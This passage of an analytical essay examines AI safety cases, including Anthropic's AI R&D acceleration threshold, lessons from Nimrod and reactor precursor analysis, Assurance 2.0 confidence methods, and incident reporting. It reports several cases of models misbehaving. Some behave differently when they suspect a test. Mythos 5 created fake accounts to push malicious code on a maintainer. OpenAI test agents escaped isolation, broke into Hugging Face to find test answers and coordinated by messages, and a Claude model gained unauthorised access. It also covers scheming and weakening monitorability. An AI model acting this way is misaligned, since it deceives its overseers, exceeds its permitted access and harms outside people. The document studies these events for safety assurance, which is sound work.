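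The pace of progress must be double both the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computers, so that continuing the trend would probably bring still faster progress. The threshold could be set elsewhere, and OpenAI's 2025 framework uses a fivefold speed-up sustained for several months for its most serious level of self-improvement.

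Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version, which METR read, and considered it more likely too high than too low. Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the report's own figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

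In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean a 76-fold gain in a year rather than an 81-fold one. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell these apart, so the public statement may have been accurate, but it gave readers little idea how close the judgement was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

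METR's wider study shows how uncertain the measurement is. Over 11 weeks, its researchers reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't do much to narrow that range. In METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help competitors speed up.

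On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had said in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, with some uncertainty. The statements are compatible because the first is about the direction of the company's research and the second is about a single model.

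One reason to let a forecast count is that safeguards would probably come too late if the threshold depended on observed effects. A speed-up appears in benchmark scores only after the research that caused it, and Anthropic had acknowledged in an earlier version of the filing that it once missed a significant acceleration until after it happened. Wrongly forecasting that a model will cross a threshold also does less harm than wrongly forecasting that it will stay below, because the first error mainly leads to unnecessary precautions and the second can leave people exposed to a dangerous model.

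But readers can't check this forecast. As Zinner points out, Anthropic doesn't specify in the filing which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and the company's redactions kept METR from sharing its forecasts for future models.

The consequences of the announcement are also unclear. Under the policy, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work, use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and attempt unusually ambitious security projects. It would delay development to make a strong case for safety if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a similar model. It must get an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a *model* that has crossed the threshold. But Anthropic announced that a trend had crossed it, and said it was still evaluating the implications.

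### Hazard categories in reactors and aircraft

Aircraft regulators classify failures by their worst effect, so a flight control program belongs in the strictest category as soon as designers decide what it will control, and good test results don't move it to a lower one. Reactor hazards likewise follow from physical facts that engineers can calculate before the plant runs, such as how much radioactive material the core contains and how much heat it gives off after shutdown.

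AI thresholds also start from severe consequences, but whether a model falls into the strict category depends largely on its test results. The same tests both determine how demanding the safety case has to be and provide much of its evidence. If testers miss an ability, the developer underestimates the danger and faces fewer demands to look for that ability.

Boeing's classification of the 737 MAX's MCAS program showed that aircraft regulators don't entirely escape this problem. AI developers also have a practical reason to use tests. A general-purpose model has no fixed job, so developers can't work out its worst failure from what it is meant to do. And if every model that could write about viruses went into the strictest category, a small student project would need the same safety case as the most capable model.

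One of Anthropic's "capability or usage" thresholds is already closer to the aviation approach. The threshold for misaligned AI applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to act independently and deceive. A developer can check the first two conditions from its own records of what work a model does and which systems it can reach, without using the model's test scores.

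## The case that such arguments cannot be trusted, and the reply

Every method described so far depends on judgement, and the people who write a safety case usually want the system approved. Frequent accidents would eventually expose a bad argument, but if there have been no accidents, the argument can remain accepted for years.

### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire while flying over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, which BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had finished 18 months before the fire. They had spent nearly four years and over £400,000 on it, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

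*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during in-flight refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe. The design flaws behind the fire dated from 1969, 1979 and 1989, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, and earlier incidents should have served as warnings. BAE's analysts had listed the fire hazard without properly assessing it. They had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including this one.

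Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". In a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, he blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed that had little reason to search hard for a fatal flaw.

Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave's view that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have found the fire risks and prevented the loss. He therefore did not blame the method, but this is only a partial defence of it, because neither the ministry nor its independent adviser caught the problem in time. If reviewers can't tell a careless safety case from a careful one before an aircraft catches fire, they will do no better with a hazard that has never caused an accident.

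### Arguing towards a conclusion

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem is the task of arguing that a system is safe. People given that task tend to look for evidence that the system is safe and overlook evidence that it isn't, which psychologists call confirmation bias. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she adds that one can always argue that something is safe, and that there is almost no evidence that safety cases work.

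A regulator who reads the argument may also pick up the applicant's way of thinking. Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld, questioned this in *NYTimes* (2014), a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers. He asked why the specialists who approve civil aircraft designs on the FAA's behalf, many of whom work for the manufacturers, don't suffer badly from the same bias. The safety record of airliners made this a good question at the time, but the 737 MAX has since weakened it, because certification didn't catch Boeing's mistaken assumption that pilots would quickly correct MCAS.

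Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, called this a "bold statement". Even if the claim is true, it is weak evidence against safety cases, because drilling for oil at sea would be dangerous under any rules.

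Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept that confirmation bias is a credible worry but reject some other criticisms, such as the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. But that claim fits AI rather well, and Habli and Feakins later made much the same complaint about AI safety cases. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins also point out that critics could ask of any safety activity whether it is worth the cost. That is fair, but it isn't a reason to trust a particular safety case.

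### High assurance on a short schedule

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, doubts that AI companies will produce high-assurance safety cases for AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. In early 2025 he put the chance below 20% if companies build such AI within four years. He uses "high assurance" to mean something like a 0.25% limit on the chance that a company causes an existential catastrophe over its lifetime.

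Scheming is one obstacle, and Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 15% chance that all the evidence about a model's design and behaviour would look reassuring. Even then, he would put the probability of scheming at around 3%, and the company would need to show that other measures reduced the risk from scheming more than tenfold. Restricting and monitoring the model might do that, but he saw about a 40% chance that a tenfold reduction would be impossible without unacceptable sacrifices. The company would also have to keep the world's most capable governments from stealing the model.

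Earlier AI systems could speed up the safety work. On his optimistic estimate they would add about six years' worth, but five of those years would come from systems that might need demanding safety cases of their own.

Greenblatt doesn't expect companies to stop if they fail to make a safety case, because a pause would last years and a company that paused would lose its place among the leaders. He also wouldn't want the more responsible companies to pause alone. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it rewrote its policy in 2026. Greenblatt's percentages are personal judgements with no track record to support them, but this part of his argument doesn't depend on them.

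If companies will go ahead anyway, aiming for a safety case can lead researchers to collect the wrong evidence. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and researchers can afford only one of two tests. The first is a task that every dangerous model and half of the harmless ones can do. A model that fails it is harmless, but one that passes is only 18% likely to be dangerous. The second is a trap that catches half of the dangerous models and none of the harmless ones. A model that falls into it is certainly dangerous, but one that doesn't still has about a 5% chance of being dangerous.

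A developer writing a safety case will prefer the first test, because only that one can clear a model. Greenblatt prefers the second, because proof of danger might persuade a company or a government to act, while an 18% chance probably wouldn't. He also worries that writing a safety case inclines researchers to argue that the model is safe.

Joshua Clymer, another AI safety researcher, has had a better experience with safety cases. He says that thinking about them drew his attention to misbehaviour too rare to show up in tests but common enough to occur in use. A fault that appears once in a million conversations has a 99% chance of not appearing in 10,000 tests, yet it will appear about 1,000 times in a billion conversations.

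### Twenty good hazards and one bad one

Some researchers have tried to make safety cases easier to judge by calculating a confidence figure for the whole argument from figures for its parts. In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve such methods. They found that nine could each give implausible results in at least one example. They had no suitable worked example to build on for the other three.

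One of the nine methods gives each piece of evidence three scores, which add up to one, for how far it supports a claim, how far it undermines the claim and how much remains uncertain. Graydon and Holloway applied this method to a system with 21 hazards, most with a support score of 0.80. The support score for the claim that engineers had dealt with all the hazards was 0.801.

They then supposed that the evidence that one hazard was controlled had collapsed, leaving scores of 0.05 in support and 0.90 against. The overall support fell only to 0.765, and the method still rated the argument acceptable. Each hazard counts for one twenty-first of the total, so a drop of 0.75 in the support for one hazard lowers the overall support by only about 0.036. But one uncontrolled hazard can destroy an aircraft, as the Nimrod's hot pipe did.

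The result also depended on how the analyst drew up the hazard list. When Graydon and Holloway merged 19 of the well-controlled hazards into one, overall support fell to 0.079 and the argument became unacceptable, although neither the system nor the evidence had changed. Another method gave 90% confidence in a system's safety when the assessor was 99.9% sure that the hazard list was complete, and still gave 86% when the assessor was only 0.1% sure.

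These examples show that a plausible worked example is poor evidence for a method, though not that every such calculation is wrong. Most of the methods had little else to support them. Most practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) were also sceptical of quantitative methods, with 13 of 19 holding a negative opinion and only one a positive opinion.

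### Logic first and probabilities last

Bloomfield and Rushby give the most thorough reply in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). In their approach to safety cases, assessors first check the logic of the argument, then look for reasons why it might be wrong, and calculate probabilities only if the argument survives both steps.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, by Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), has an example that shows the steps. They expanded part of the published template for arguing that a model can't help with serious cyberattacks. One claim is that the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. It has three subclaims:

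- monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day;
- the developer updates the safety case within five days of that;
- the developer takes the model offline within one day of finding that the case no longer holds.

The days add up to seven, but the claim follows only if nobody loses time between the steps. Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to write this condition down as a "side-claim" and justify it. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that if the subclaims only "strongly suggest" a conclusion, the reasoning step is either wrong or missing a subclaim, and the gap may hide a safety flaw. In an argument about hazards, the side-claim would be that the list of hazards is complete.

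Next, reviewers look for defeaters. In the example, staff under pressure might not follow the emergency procedure, and attackers try hard to avoid detection. The developer has to refute each defeater, change the system or the argument to deal with it, or accept it as a remaining doubt. *Assessing Confidence in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) requires the developer to accept a doubt consciously and record that decision in the safety case. The developer must also consider how doubts add up, since ten minor warnings from a code-checking program might be tolerable when a hundred would not be.

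Assessors weigh evidence by comparing how likely it would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. This counters confirmation bias, and it would have helped with the Nimrod safety case. The last of the aircraft's design flaws dated from 1989, so when work on the safety case began in 2001, only about 12 of the 30 years of flying were relevant to the finished design. If that design caused a fatal fire once every 20 years on average, it would still have had a 55% chance of going 12 years without one. The fire-free record should therefore have less than doubled the odds that the aircraft was safe.

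### Calculating confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby used to calculate confidence in a claim by multiplying the confidence in its subclaims, or by adding up the doubts about them. Both methods gave very low confidence for any large argument. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they instead choose the formula according to how the subclaims support the claim.

Suppose an assessor wants to know that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning leftover instructions that should never run but might after a fault. Testing gives 95% confidence and an automated analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two methods fail independently, the probability that both miss it is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. But if the assessor is only 90% confident that the methods are independent enough, the combined confidence falls to 0.995 × 0.90, or just under 90%.

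This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, which makes little sense, because adding a second method doesn't make the tests worse. The formula gives no credit when the side-claim fails. Bloomfield and Rushby also offer a cautious rule for methods that may overlap, which is to use the higher of the two figures. That would give 95% here.

For separate hazards, they average the confidence in each subclaim, weighted by that hazard's share of the risk. They admit that their formulas aren't very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many, which seems to be the problem in the example with 21 hazards. They reply that the calculation would never take place, because nobody could honestly judge a subclaim with 5% confidence to be true, so the argument would already have failed the logic check. For the incomplete hazard list, they multiply confidence in the rest of the argument by confidence in the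 side-claim that the list is complete. If confidence in the rest is 90%, near-total distrust of the list takes the result to almost zero instead of 86%.

This deals with the extreme cases but can miss milder ones. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that each of 20 hazards is under control and 60% confident about the last, and accepts all 21 subclaims as true. With equal weights, the average confidence is 93%. But the chance that all the hazards are under control can't be higher than 60%, the figure for the weakest subclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend their older formulas as an extra check for such weak points, and multiplying the confidence figures together would give about 21%.

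The choice of formula can therefore matter more than the evidence. In their summary, three subclaims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80% give an overall confidence anywhere from 55% to 99.7%, depending on how the assessor thinks the subclaims are related. They sensibly see the figures mainly as a way to compare arguments and decide where to put more work.

### A panel of 50 simulated experts

Barrett and colleagues tried Assurance 2.0 on the cyber template. To estimate probabilities for its defeaters, they ran 50 copies of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, as a panel of experts. They gave the copies 40 different roles, such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy estimated a probability, received a summary of the panel's answers and estimated again, until the answers were close together or five rounds had passed. The final average gave more weight to copies whose answers had changed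 least.

The test of the panel used 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. All of them dated from after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, even though the humans could use more recent news.

That is encouraging, but the panel's answers were less extreme than the humans', and cautious answers can be well calibrated without being very useful. The questions were also about world events. Nobody has a set of questions with known answers about whether doubts in AI safety cases were justified, so the test can't show that the panel is good at judging such doubts.

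These are its estimates that each defeater would hold:

| Defeater | Probability |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own data undermine the tests | 73% |
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% |
| Serious attacks stay secret | 69% |
| Combined scores hide real abilities | 68% |
| Developers have reasons not to shut a model down | 67% |
| Evaluators under pressure choose biased tasks | 66% |
| Developers can't see how others enhance the model | 62% |
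| The model schemes and evades further training | 19% |

Barrett and colleagues call all but the last "highly likely", though 62% is low for that description. If the estimates are right, the chance that none of the eight defeaters holds is at most 27%, and about 1 in 3,700 if the defeaters are independent. But a defeater can hold without making the model dangerous, and Barrett and colleagues expected further work on the safety case to remove or reduce most of them. The trial therefore gives a reason not to rely on the template as published, but it doesn't show that a finished argument of this kind would fail.

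Ten repeated runs gave similar answers, which shows only that the procedure is repeatable. Graydon and Holloway point out that a method that always reported medium confidence would be repeatable too. Fifty copies of one model also share its blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people.

Each part of an argument needs more confidence than the whole. For the seven-day claim, Barrett and colleagues put their confidence in the three subclaims at 48%, 81% and 56%, which gives about 22% for the whole claim when multiplied. Bloomfield and Rushby later confirmed that multiplying is exactly right here, because each step depends on the one before. For 95% confidence in a fragment with seven parts, each part would need 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach that level for claims about the future, and a complete safety case has far more than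 seven parts.

### Who does the challenging

Assurance 2.0 would probably have stopped the Nimrod safety case. The case left 40% of its hazards open, so assessors would have had to reject it as incomplete before anyone debated how safe the aircraft was. The method is therefore a good answer to the sceptics when the problem is careless work.

Searching for defeaters is less of an answer to bias, because someone still has to decide when a defeater has been dealt with, and a developer that wants to release a model may accept a weak reply. One proposed measure of confidence is the share of identified defeaters that have been resolved, but a team that looked for only three and resolved them all would get a perfect score. Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in outsiders explicitly to find flaws. This should help if the outsiders have enough time and access, though the Nimrod's independent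 adviser shows that independence alone isn't enough.

Good challengers leave most of Greenblatt's objection unanswered. They may show that a safety case fails, but that changes nothing if the company releases the model anyway. They could still produce the kind of evidence he wants, since a defeater that nobody can answer may be a clear warning of danger.

There is also no good evidence yet that systems whose safety cases survive this sort of challenge are safer. Graydon and Holloway suggest checking whether systems with higher confidence scores went on to have fewer accidents. Researchers could do that for aircraft or oil platforms if companies shared their files, but not for a kind of accident that has never happened.

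## Whether tests and near misses can replace an accident record

How far to trust a safety case for an accident that has never happened depends largely on how much tests and minor incidents reveal about that accident. If they reveal enough, assessors can check the argument against them, which answers much of the sceptics' objection. Otherwise, the argument rests mostly on judgement, even if it has survived many challenges.

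### Tests that resemble real use

A run of tests without failures supports a claim about a system's failure rate only if the tests reflect the system's operational profile, which is the mix of situations it meets in real use.

Suppose an AI model gives a dangerous answer in 1% of conversations about one topic and in no others. If the topic comes up in one test in 1,000 but in one real conversation in 20, the failure rate is one in 100,000 during testing and one in 2,000 after release. The developer would have about a 90% chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 tests, but should expect about 500 in the first million real conversations.

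A reactor protection system has a narrow operational profile, which is why engineers could test the one at Sizewell B realistically. Nobody can specify the profile of a general-purpose AI model before release, because users keep finding new uses for it. A developer can replay conversations that people had with the previous model, which is probably the best approximation available, but those conversations leave out tasks that the previous model was too weak to attempt.

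Hostile users deliberately change the usage profile. A fault that appears in one in ten million ordinary conversations looks negligible, but an attacker who finds it can trigger it every time and tell others how. Testers can measure how much skilled effort it takes to find such a fault, but they have to guess how hard attackers will try before they can estimate a yearly risk.

Failures also come in clusters. Salako and Zhao give the example of a driverless car that makes several mistakes in a row after a sudden change in driving conditions. An AI agent that misunderstands its task at the start may likewise act wrongly at every later step, so 1,000 tasks of 1,000 steps each are closer to 1,000 tests than to a million. Salako and Zhao also found scenarios in which a few failures leave an assessor more confident than a record with no failures would, probably because the failures show that the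 tests can detect them.

Updates are also a problem, because a changed system is strictly a new one and its count starts again from zero. Salako and Zhao describe research on carrying evidence over when there is good reason to think the new version is no worse than the old. That may be reasonable after a small repair, but for a new AI model with new abilities, the claim that it is no worse than the old one is most of what the safety case has to prove.

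### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a valve, software can behave differently in a test than in an emergency. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and cut their pollution only during the test. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An AI model can learn to recognise a test without anyone programming it to.

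*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published by the UK's AI Security Institute on 2 December, reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be under evaluation. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 also covered this result in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). According to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic says the model's real-world behaviour is harder to predict because it more often voiced suspicion of being tested than other recent Claude models did.

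A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, and may still behave as usual if it does believe it. Anthropic tried to measure the effect on behaviour by having an investigator examine the model's internal activity in a set of audit conversations. Awareness of a test seemed to shape a real choice in 43% of them, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the choices changed, or even whether they became better or worse.

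A model can also suspect that it is being tested without saying so in its written reasoning. Anthropic described Mythos 5's awareness of tests as significant and not always put into words. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* reports that some earlier models had unspoken suspicions at rates of 16% in safety tests and 26% in coding benchmarks, but under 1% in normal use. So these models could detect some difference between the tests and real use.

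To see what this does to a count of clean tests, take the standard run of 4,602 tests without a failure. A cautious assessor might ignore every clean result in which the model suspected a test, and assume that the remaining tests do represent real use:

| Share of tests ignored | Tests left | Failure probability ruled out with 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,602 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 43% | about 2,620 | about 1 in 570 |
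| 96% | about 184 | about 1 in 40 |
| All | 0 | None |

At 43%, the assessor can make up the loss with more tests. At 96%, getting back to one in 1,000 would take about 115,000 tests, and at 100% no number would be enough. The 43% and 96% figures come from different tests and measure different things, so they show a range of possible effects, not an estimate for Mythos 5.2.

A cautious assessor who discards the runs in which a model suspects it is being tested may be discarding good evidence. Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If it does, those runs are as informative as the others. Researchers can check this by suppressing the model's internal signs of suspicion and repeating the tests. When Anthropic did this with an earlier Claude model, the model behaved more deceptively, so at least some of its good behaviour depended on the suspicion.

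A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a weaker reason to discount bad results than good ones. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but for invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model appears to think that nothing is real.

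Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because the models were trained better or because they recognized that they were being tested. More clean results of the same kind can't show which explanation is right, because we would expect them in either case.

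### How close a reactor came to melting

Since tests leave this much doubt, assessors can look at real incidents that stopped short of an accident. The NRC has done this for reactors since 1979, on the advice of Lewis and colleagues, through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. The NRC's analysts take the plant's event and fault trees, mark whatever failed in the incident as failed, and leave everything else at its usual probability. They then calculate the chance that the same incident would have ended in core damage. An incident counts as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

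In the made-up plant with two backup pumps, each pump fails on 1% of demands. Suppose the plant loses its normal cooling, the first pump fails and the second one works. If the pumps fail independently, the chance of core damage once the first pump had failed was one in 100. If a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both, the chance was about one in nine. Nobody was hurt in either case, but the plant's owner has much more reason to worry in the second.

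The risk was harder to calculate in a real case at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the high-pressure water inside. The lining had held, so the analysts had to estimate the chance that it would have given way during the previous year. They also had to estimate the chance that the emergency cooling would then have failed. That chance was higher than usual because debris could have blocked the system that recirculates spilled water, and the high-pressure pumps also had a weakness.

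The analysts concluded that these problems had added about 6 in 1,000 to the probability of core damage that year. That is 120 times the Reactor Safety Study's central estimate for a year of normal operation. The estimate for the lining depended on engineering calculations and judgement, because no reactor had run in that condition before.

Adding up the probabilities for many incidents gives a rough accident rate. The programme's first study found 169 precursors in American records from 1969 to 1979 and put the rate of severe core damage at between one in 600 and one in 220 reactor-years. The industry thought this was far too high. At the lower rate, American plants would have had about eight core melts in their roughly 5,000 reactor-years, but they have had one, at Three Mile Island. Owners improved their plants after that accident, which explains part of the gap, but the calculation probably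 also exaggerated the risk.

Precursors are still much better than no data. They give regulators events to learn from, and an incident that doesn't fit the fault and event trees shows analysts what they have left out. But to estimate how close an incident came to disaster, analysts have to know what else would have had to go wrong and how likely those failures were, and for that they use the same trees as any other reactor risk calculation.

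### Why pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

In 1976 the FAA and NASA set up a confidential reporting system for near misses. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes names before sharing the reports. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, though this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA is a better recipient than the FAA because it can't punish anyone. Shaffer Shane, in *AI incident reporting*, notes that authorities already collect and investigate incidents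 in aviation and medicine, and wants something similar for AI.

Voluntary reports are good for finding causes but poor for estimating rates, because nobody knows what share of mistakes people report. A rise in reports may only mean that more pilots have heard of the reporting scheme. Many airlines also analyse the data that aircraft record on every flight, so they can calculate what share of landings were dangerously fast.

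### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models' hacking ability, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got around the controls isolating them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A major aim was to find answers to the test questions. They obtained a limited amount of private data, but OpenAI's customer data was not affected.

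The breach had its own precursors. In late May, an OpenAI team saw one agent leaving messages for others and noticed internet access that the rules didn't allow. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service. Security staff repaired it without understanding its wider significance, and the tests resumed. The monitoring alarm that led to the full discovery came only on 19 July. If someone in May had asked what else would have to go wrong before the agents reached another company, OpenAI might have had seven weeks' warning.

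OpenAI's investigation also found that the tasks agents discussed with one another during the breach were mostly ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 198 of the 898 tasks in the test but 93% of the tasks discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. A developer can act on this evidence about causes, for example by giving models an acceptable way to give up, without knowing the overall risk of a catastrophe.

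That overall risk is much harder to estimate from the breach. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot", but it is unclear what it was a near miss for. The agents were trying to get a good test result, and a disaster might have required a different aim, longer access or control of more important systems. Suppose one analyst thinks three more things had to go wrong, each with a 10% chance, while another thinks it was two, each with a 30% chance. The first would put the chance of disaster at 0.1% and the second at 9%. AI developers have no accepted list of the steps leading to a disaster that could settle the disagreement.

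Counting incidents doesn't solve this either. An OpenAI spokesperson called the breach unprecedented in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), but a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside system as early as January. Anthropic learned of that case only in August, as it explains in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its first search, of test records in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, had found three incidents and missed this one. It then searched a far larger collection and found no others as serious. AISI's test of Mythos 5 was a separate incident, in which the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The three sets of records give very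 different rates:

| Records | Incidents | Number of runs or records | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking test of Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 | 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's first search | 3 | about 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's widest search | 4 | about 481 million | 1 in 120 million |

These figures are compatible. AISI had deliberately given one model internet access and a hard hacking task, while Anthropic's widest search covered several models doing many kinds of work, often without hacking. The incidents also differ in severity. But an assessor who wants a rate for ordinary use has to decide which records resemble ordinary use, and that choice could change the estimate by a factor of millions.

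Anthropic's four incidents also shared a cause. One outside partner had built all the tests involved, and a configuration mistake connected them to the real internet, although Claude had been told it was in a simulation. Treating the incidents as four independent failures would be as doubtful as treating the three meltdowns at Fukushima as independent.

All of these counts depend on someone noticing the incidents. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they had expected. If that continues, a fall in recorded incidents could mean that models are behaving better or that monitors are missing more misbehavior.

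### What companies have to report

Even a near miss that a company notices may never enter a shared record. The working definition of an incident in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes events that could have caused harm but didn't. Current laws are narrower. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. But state officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

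OpenAI did notify the European Union. The legal position there is less clear, because the EU's definition of a serious incident covers serious harm to property, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that this appears to mean physical objects. A break-in that damages only data might therefore not count, though the European Commission's guidelines for AI models are meant to avoid this problem. GovAI found that even when a company does report, EU rules don't require an independent investigation, or require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

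GovAI recommends that governments make companies report near misses, including those that happen during training, testing and internal use. Including tests is important for a record of precursors because the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents all happened during tests. GovAI also wants independent investigations of the most serious cases, rules about which data developers must keep, and trials of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

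That last proposal resembles the FAA's waiver, but a pilot risks little by reporting a mistake anonymously, while an AI company that reports a breach may help its competitors or attract lawsuits. Required reports would probably also be more useful for estimating rates, provided companies report how many tests they ran as well as what went wrong.

### Gradual deployment

Developers can also build a record by releasing a system in stages. Waymo first ran its cars with a human ready to take over, then without one in a few areas, and then expanded. By June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel. In an analysis reported by Fortune in November, Waymo found that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

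Human drivers would probably have had at least several hundred injury crashes over those 270 million miles, so a gap this large is very unlikely to be luck. The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. At the US rate of about 1.2 traffic deaths per 100 million miles, that distance would produce about three deaths. Even if Waymo's cars were no safer than the average driver, they would have about a 17% chance of one death or none.

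The record is also evidence only about similar driving. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars drove into a construction closure. A car can spend years on city streets without meeting a situation like that. Waymo also changes its software, so the total mileage is good evidence only if each version is at least as safe as the last. That is easier to believe of a car, whose job stays much the same, than of an AI model that people keep giving new kinds of work.

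A more basic problem is that a clean record gives little assurance against a catastrophe when use is about to expand. If a developer has had no accidents in a million uses and then expands to ten million more, an observer with no prior opinion about the accident rate should put the chance of at least one accident in the next stage at about 91%. The developer can learn the rate of dented bumpers with little harm, but it would learn the rate of catastrophes from the event it was trying to prevent. Most people think a catastrophe is much less likely than 91%, but their reasons have little to do with the clean record.

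Defenders of gradual release can reply that smaller accidents will come first. This argument works fairly well for cars, because the same mistake can cause a bruise or a death depending on speed and luck, so injury crashes provide some evidence about fatal ones. The incidents of 2026 suggest that some AI failures give similar warnings. But studying models that break rules to pass a test may teach us little about a model that hides a harmful aim, and so keeps a clean record, until it has enough access to succeed.

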